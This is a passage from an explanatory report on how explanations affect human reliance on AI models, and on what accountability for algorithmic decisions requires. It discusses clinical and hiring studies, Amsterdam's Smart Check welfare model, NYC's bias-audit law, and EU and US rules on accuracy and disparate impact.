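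The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested only one kind of model on one task, with participants who were not property experts. Still, showing people the weight that caused the error made them worse at correcting the price.

### Doctors and a biased model

Experts might do better in their own field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

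The clinicians then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
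| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did little to prevent this. With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them (before rounding), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even with explanations, though, clinicians using the biased model were clearly less accurate than they had been with no AI.

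Clinicians can miss a model's mistake even when its explanation contains the clue they need. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high risk of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are outside the lungs and irrelevant to pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heatmap marks a location without giving a reason, so the clinician has to work out that a bright patch over the bones means the model is responding to age.

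Explanations also add little to accuracy in studies of ordinary, unbiased models. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, although it increased trust and confidence. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

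### True but irrelevant information

If explanations raise trust without improving judgement, a developer could use them to make a bad model look good. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass.

The model is 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate. The model differs from that rule only in predicting that Black men will fail, so its lower accuracy means that most of the Black men in the records had passed.

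The researchers showed 83 people a model's predictions for eight candidates and asked them to judge whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little more than the prediction, the candidate's profile and the name of the prestigious university where the model was developed. Another group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The last group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates with their real results. All the information was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

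People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

The study was small, and the researchers chose the details to mislead. An explanation that listed race and gender as the only features the model used might well have had the opposite effect. But explanations commonly include accuracy figures and similar past cases, so a developer could produce a similar one without meaning to deceive.

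### Accepting more advice or judging it better

An explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't help anyone spot an error. The share of decisions a person gets right, when the choice is simply to accept or reject the advice, is

a × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected),

where *a* is the share of the advice that is correct. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice tends to raise the total.

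Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of this sum in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some also saw a short written argument for the AI's answer.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
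| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations raised the share of right decisions by three percentage points, entirely because people accepted more of the correct advice. People also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, though that difference could be due to chance. If the AI had been right about only 30% of the cars and people had responded in the same way, about 49% of their decisions would have been right with or without explanations.

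Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This made them accept more correct advice, but they rejected only 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. People treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Disagreement might have served as a warning, but it did not change people's decisions.

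Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. When they overruled the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one about two times in three. An institution whose model is usually right might therefore welcome explanations that make staff more likely to accept its answers. But the same explanations would be dangerous when the model is wrong about a whole class of patients, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

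Earlier research suggests the same. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

### Designs that help

Changing when people see the model can prevent some of the harm. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price every apartment before they knew a model existed. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their own. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who didn't, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

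In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than people who saw no warning, whether or not they could see the model's weights. A hospital could train a second model to raise such warnings, but they would catch errors only in unusual cases. An 80-year-old with breathing trouble is an ordinary patient, so such a warning would probably not have exposed the model that confused age with pneumonia.

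Making people decide before they see a model's prediction is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A radiologist who has to record a diagnosis before seeing each prediction loses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. A hospital could limit the requirement to cases where a mistake would be most serious.

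Explanations may also work better when people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that being able to verify a claim is a better predictor of how people rely on AI than being given an explanation. For example, a loan officer can look up an account to see whether the applicant missed a payment in March, but not to see whether the missed payment contributed 15.5 points.

### Finding faults before anyone relies on the model

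Developers have more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, so they can compare explanations for many cases, form a suspicion and test it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which this worked better than a test score. They trained two models to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, after removing many misleading words from one model's training data.

| Accuracy | Original model | Cleaned model |
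|---|---|---|
| On held-out messages from the same collection | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| On new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-out score would have chosen the worse model. LIME showed that the original model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism messages. When people recruited online saw explanations from both models, most could pick the one that worked better on the web pages. Another group, with no training in machine learning, improved the original model by marking words for removal. Different people did each of the three rounds, which took 3.6 minutes per person on average, so an improved model took just under 11 minutes of work.

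The researchers also built a deliberately bad model to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME highlight the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from asking the same students twice.

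Similar faults turn up in medicine. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The visits did predict death in the hospital's records, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. A developer who finds such a feature can remove it and retrain the model before it affects any patient. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should test and certify a model's outputs instead of trying to explain black boxes to users, but it still accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

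### Contesting a refusal

An applicant who is refused credit can catch a mistake in their own case without judging the whole model. If they learn that a missed payment lowered their score, they can check whether they missed it, and send the lender proof if they didn't. Some laws give people a right to reasons partly for this purpose.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender could give a refused applicant a SHAP list of 100 features, or say that another $200 of income would have been enough. The counterfactual is easier to act on, and the applicant can test it by applying again with a higher income.

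Most refusals have several counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender telling a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. The lender doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation is true, but she can't discover the discrimination from it. Someone with access to the model could find it by changing the applicant's gender and running the model again.

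An applicant who receives the right explanation and proves that the lender's records are wrong may still gain nothing unless someone at the lender has to look at the evidence and can change the decision.

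## What does accountability require beyond a good model?

A benefits agency can use an accurate model and still leave the people it wrongly refuses without a remedy. Bovens defines an institution as accountable if it must explain itself to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. For individual decisions, this requires six things: someone responsible, records, reasons given to the person affected, a way for outsiders to check the system, a way to appeal, and consequences for errors.

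### One refused claim

Suppose an agency buys a model that flags benefit claims likely to involve undeclared income. Of the claims that staff refuse after a flag, 95% break the rules. One claimant shares a flat, and the flatmate pays half the rent, €600 a month, into the claimant's account. The model treated those payments as wages and flagged the claim, and a caseworker refused it.

| Step | How it can fail for this claimant |
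|---|---|
| Someone is responsible | The agency blames the vendor's score, and the vendor replies that the agency chose the threshold |
| Records exist | The vendor has since updated the model, and nobody saved the version or the data behind this score |
| The person gets reasons | The letter says that income was "not fully declared" and doesn't mention the €600 payments |
| An outsider can check | The contract keeps the model secret, so no auditor learns that many wrongly refused claimants share flats |
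| The person can appeal | The appeal officer has only the same score to go on and defers to it |
| Errors have consequences | The claimant wins, but nobody corrects the model, and it flags the next person who shares a flat |

A more accurate model would make such refusals rarer without repairing any of these steps. If the agency refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of the refusals are wrong. Suppose half the letters give a reason specific enough to answer, 40% of the people who get such a letter appeal, and 75% of those appeals succeed. If nobody with a vague letter wins, the number of people who get their money is

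500 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 75.

The other 425 people get no help. Because the shares of people who get through each step multiply, even a perfect appeal body would help only 100 people as long as half the letters were vague. Putting a usable reason in every letter would double the number helped, from 75 to 150.

Appeals fix one case at a time. An agency that had to find the cause of each successful appeal might discover the problem with rent payments and correct it for everyone, including people who never appealed. A right of appeal may also do little to gain the trust of the people it is meant to protect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly.

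### Why nobody seems to be responsible

In the refused claim, the vendor chose the training data and the target. The agency chose the threshold and decided what a flag would trigger. The caseworker made the final decision, probably in a few minutes. Each controlled only part of the process and can truthfully say that the mistake depended on someone else's choice. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described this in 1996 as the problem of "many hands", and added that people readily blame the computer itself.

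Blame may also fall on the person with the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker who signed the refusal is easy to identify and discipline, though they had no say in the model and no time to check it.

The simplest remedy is to make the agency answer to the claimant for the whole decision, whoever built the model. The agency can use its contract to demand records, access and corrections from the vendor. This gives the claimant one place to complain, but it works only if the agency has enough bargaining power to get those terms. Otherwise the agency has to defend a model it can't inspect. A US court is considering whether the software company Workday can itself be liable for how it screens applicants on employers' behalf, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring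 tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Staff had to review the highest-scoring applications without any information about why the scores were high.

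The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Demands for repayment put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The 35,000 figure doesn't measure the model's errors, because investigators also found suspects in other ways, such as pursuing every parent who used a particular childcare agency.

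Parents had little chance of clearing their names. They could have to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The courts accepted this strict reading of the rules until 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The government resigned in January 2021, years after the first families had lost their money.

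A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents. But a parent whose form really lacked a signature would still have faced a ruinous bill, because the penalty was out of proportion to the mistake. Correcting the penalty required someone with the power to question the rule as well as the model's score.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to avoid a repeat of such scandals. The model would screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of the existing investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and treat groups equally.

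The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model that people can read. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, calculated how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

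| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it shows how the burden of needless investigations falls on each group. The city stated this reason publicly, so its critics could dispute it.

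The city tried the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the results without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, for example, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. This removed most of the gap.

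In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

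A more favourable account, from the research platform Openresearch Amsterdam, is that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve, but a pilot of this size could easily be too small to settle whether the model was biased. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The figure for women is about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

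In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year.

Several of the six steps worked. The city kept records and released its code, outsiders tested the model, and a named official ended the pilot after a few months, whereas the childcare scandal lasted six years. Outsiders also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had missed because it had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. By one measure, the reweighting had widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

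Other steps worked less well. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other features in response but went ahead. Elected city council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to launch. Removing features addressed the worry about bias, but not the Participation Council's question of whether the city should be scoring applicants at all.

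The city then returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found bias in their decisions too. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Stopping a model that had missed its goals was reasonable. But a woman wrongly investigated by a caseworker has the same complaint as one wrongly flagged by Smart Check, and the city has done less to address it when a caseworker made the decision.

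### What documents disclose

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards as a standard way to document a model. A card states what the model is for, what data its developers tested it on, how well it performs for different groups, and where people should not use it. Weixin Liang and colleagues audited over 32,000 cards and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation, which an agency would need when deciding whether to trust a model for its own claimants.

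A complete document can also be out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists the data the model used and the impact assessments, and describes how three employees would handle a flagged application before anyone refused it. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out cases better than staff do. It does not explain why the city stopped using the model.

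The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure by companies that build large general-purpose models, which agencies and vendors increasingly use as components. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

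The fall from 58 partly reflects a harder test. The researchers changed the indicators, required more useful information for some of them, and added companies that scored poorly. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can inflate test scores, so without this information a buyer can't tell how much of a model's reported accuracy will carry over to new cases.

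### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race, sex and combination of the two:

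impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

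For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the tool largely determines the decision, such as by outweighing every other factor. Employers judge that for themselves, so two employers could use the same software and reach different conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

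Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason not to publish it. Fines could total at most $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, while a discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more. The duty also falls on employers, but most of them lease the software, and they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

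In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

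The law also leaves auditors to decide whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) shows why this matters, using records from Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an audit that compared only registrations and hires would have missed the disparities at the shortlisting stage, where women's impact ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

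### Fair overall, unfair job by job

Pooling different jobs can hide disparities too. Suppose a vendor's software screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 35% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Sales job | 70% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 52.5% | 58% | 0.91 |

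The pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants the warehouse job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real decisions. They obtained data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model trained on how current employees in the role played then scored the applicants. The same model could serve several positions. Applicants the model did not recommend were unlikely to be considered by a human.

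Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. These popular positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the researchers found such gaps in 5.3% of positions, where matching the most favoured group's rate would have led to another 29,320 recommendations.

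The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had published a pooled analysis that found no ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues, who did not carry out an audit under Local Law 144, point out that the city's sample calculation appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers, which could hide such disparities.

The study has important limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a fairer model would have served each employer as well. A low ratio can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally. Other vendors' software may behave differently.

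The study also found a harm that no single employer could have seen. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Some employers shared a model, so a second application could produce the same score. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An applicant who persuaded one employer to reconsider would still face the same vendor elsewhere. Someone with access to the vendor's data across employers has to look for this problem, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider requiring such access for researchers.

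### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

Many policies allow governments to use a model as long as a person makes the final decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. In an earlier experiment, Green and Yiling Chen had asked people to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. They did worse than the score alone and couldn't judge the score's accuracy or their own. They also used the score in ways that raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for White defendants.

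Green's second objection is that a nominal reviewer can make a bad model seem acceptable, because the agency points to the reviewer while the reviewer relies on the model. The childcare scandal fits this description, since staff had to review high-risk applications without knowing what had made them high-risk.

Reviewing an accurate model is difficult even for careful staff. Suppose a model raises 1,000 flags and 950 are correct. A reviewer dismisses half of the 50 wrong flags but also 4% of the correct ones. That is 25 wrong flags and 38 correct ones, so most of the overrides are mistakes. The review may still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment. But the agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether the review is working.

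There is also evidence that staff can do better. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had shown staff the wrong risk score for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and White children, compared with 9% under the staff's actual decisions.

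The hotline staff heard callers' allegations, which the model did not use. Independent information like this lets a reviewer notice when a score doesn't fit the case. Many reviewers lack it, and a caseworker who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less to compare the score with.

Green does not propose removing people from decisions. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a model, that it suits the task and that reviewers can do the job the policy gives them. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the model. An agency could gather some of this evidence by mixing cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many of the errors they catch.

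### What accountability costs

Accountability takes staff time. If a specific letter takes half an hour to write, the agency needs 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees, to write one for each of the 10,000 refused claims. In the example, the letters lead to 75 more corrected refusals, so the agency spends about 67 hours of writing per additional correction, plus the time spent on the extra appeals. That is probably reasonable when the refused benefit is someone's entire income, but it is a lot of work when the benefit is a small discount.

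Appeals also take time, and the claimant usually bears the cost of waiting. An agency can take on that cost by continuing payments until the appeal ends and accepting that it won't recover all the money from people who lose.

Openness conflicts with vendors' desire to protect their products. Agencies also fear that people will cheat if they know which facts a model uses. This worry is stronger for facts that applicants report themselves than for facts the agency already holds, such as past benefits. Neither concern requires complete secrecy, because an auditor can examine a model that the public can't see.

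Privacy is another obstacle because testing for bias requires personal data. Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its applicants' records, so it ran their tests on its own computers and returned only totals for eight demographic characteristics. Lighthouse Reports found this slow and had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, journalists had fought for over a year to obtain similar material elsewhere, and Rotterdam told them it had never tested its fraud model for such bias.

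Accountability can also cost accuracy, if an agency chooses a simpler rule because people can challenge it. Suppose the agency replaces its model with a published rule that produces 550 wrongful refusals instead of 500. Every letter can now state which part of the rule the claimant failed, so 30% of the wrongful refusals are corrected on appeal instead of 15%:

| | Wrongful refusals | Corrected on appeal | Remaining |
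|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| Simple rule | 550 | 165 | 385 |

The less accurate rule leaves fewer people wrongly refused. This would remain true with up to about 607 wrongful refusals under that rule, since 70% of 607 is 425. An agency that compared only the two error rates would have chosen the complex model.

The agency can often use a complex model and still explain its decisions. If it uses the model only to decide which claims to investigate, it can base each refusal on what the investigator finds, and the letter can mention the €600 payments. The conflict between accuracy and explanation is more serious when the score itself decides the outcome, as it may in lending or hiring. When a mistake causes harm within hours, as with a missed case of sepsis, an appeal comes too late and accuracy should count for more.

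The simple rule also wrongly refuses more of the people who would never appeal, however clear the letter. In this example they make up 60% of those wrongly refused, or 330 people under the simple rule and 300 under the complex model. They may include people who are ill, don't read the language well or are afraid of officials. An agency that relies on appeals to make up for a less accurate rule should therefore recheck a random sample of all its refusals, appealed or not.

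## What does the law require besides accuracy?

An agency may write specific letters and recheck its refusals by choice or because a law requires it. Europe and the United States have laws that require institutions to give reasons, to justify practices that disadvantage a group, or to let people contest a decision. Most of these laws predate today's models. The main European rules written for AI don't yet apply to decisions such as lending and hiring, and the US federal government is withdrawing from one of its oldest protections against unintended discrimination.

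### The EU AI Act's new dates

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which are listed in Annex III, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

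These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

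A model that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting those duties. The exemption also gives the bank a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would reduce a disparity.

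### Accuracy: an "appropriate" level

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article sets no minimum accuracy. According to Recital 74, an explanatory passage, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

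This leaves the provider a lot of freedom. The provider of the loan model in the first section could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%, the same as a rule that flags nobody. Epic could have declared the AUC from its own tests of its first sepsis model, which used its own definition of sepsis. Another article requires the instructions to report performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". The instructions go to the deployer, so a refused applicant may never see them.

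Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

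A single legal minimum for accuracy would make little sense, because surgeons and lenders need different thresholds and care about different mistakes. The law could still require a measure that reflects the harm those mistakes cause, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not.

US law has no general requirement that predictions be accurate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", but this requirement applies to the facts in a person's file. A bureau could record every payment correctly and still sell a score that predicts default badly.

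### Fairness: European data rules

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Under this rule, the developer of the cost model in the Obermeyer study would have had to write down the assumption that cost measured medical need, and someone might then have objected.

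The article doesn't specify a measure of fairness. A provider could equalise recall across groups, or false positive rates, or neither, as long as the result doesn't break discrimination law. Under EU rules on indirect discrimination, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A court would ask whether the employer or lender could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way, a question with no fixed numerical answer.

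Testing for bias often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. The 2026 regulation added an Article 4a that allows institutions to process such data when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The institution must limit access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article also allows deployers to process such data, but does not require them to test for bias. Providers have no such duty either until December 2027, when the one in Article 10 starts.

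### Fairness: disparate impact in the United States

The US doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many more Black than White candidates, and the company had not shown that either predicted performance. The court held that this was illegal whether or not the company meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine and its three-stage test into employment law in 1991, requiring employers to show that such a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

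On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, it directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Several agencies have acted on it or moved in the same direction:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rule on equal access to credit from 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that it received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.
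- The Transportation Department said in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil-rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

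Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the laws on age discrimination and housing. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, and that the original rule relied only on legislative history. Opponents point to 50 years in which Congress, courts and regulators treated disparate impact as part of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the rule change in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

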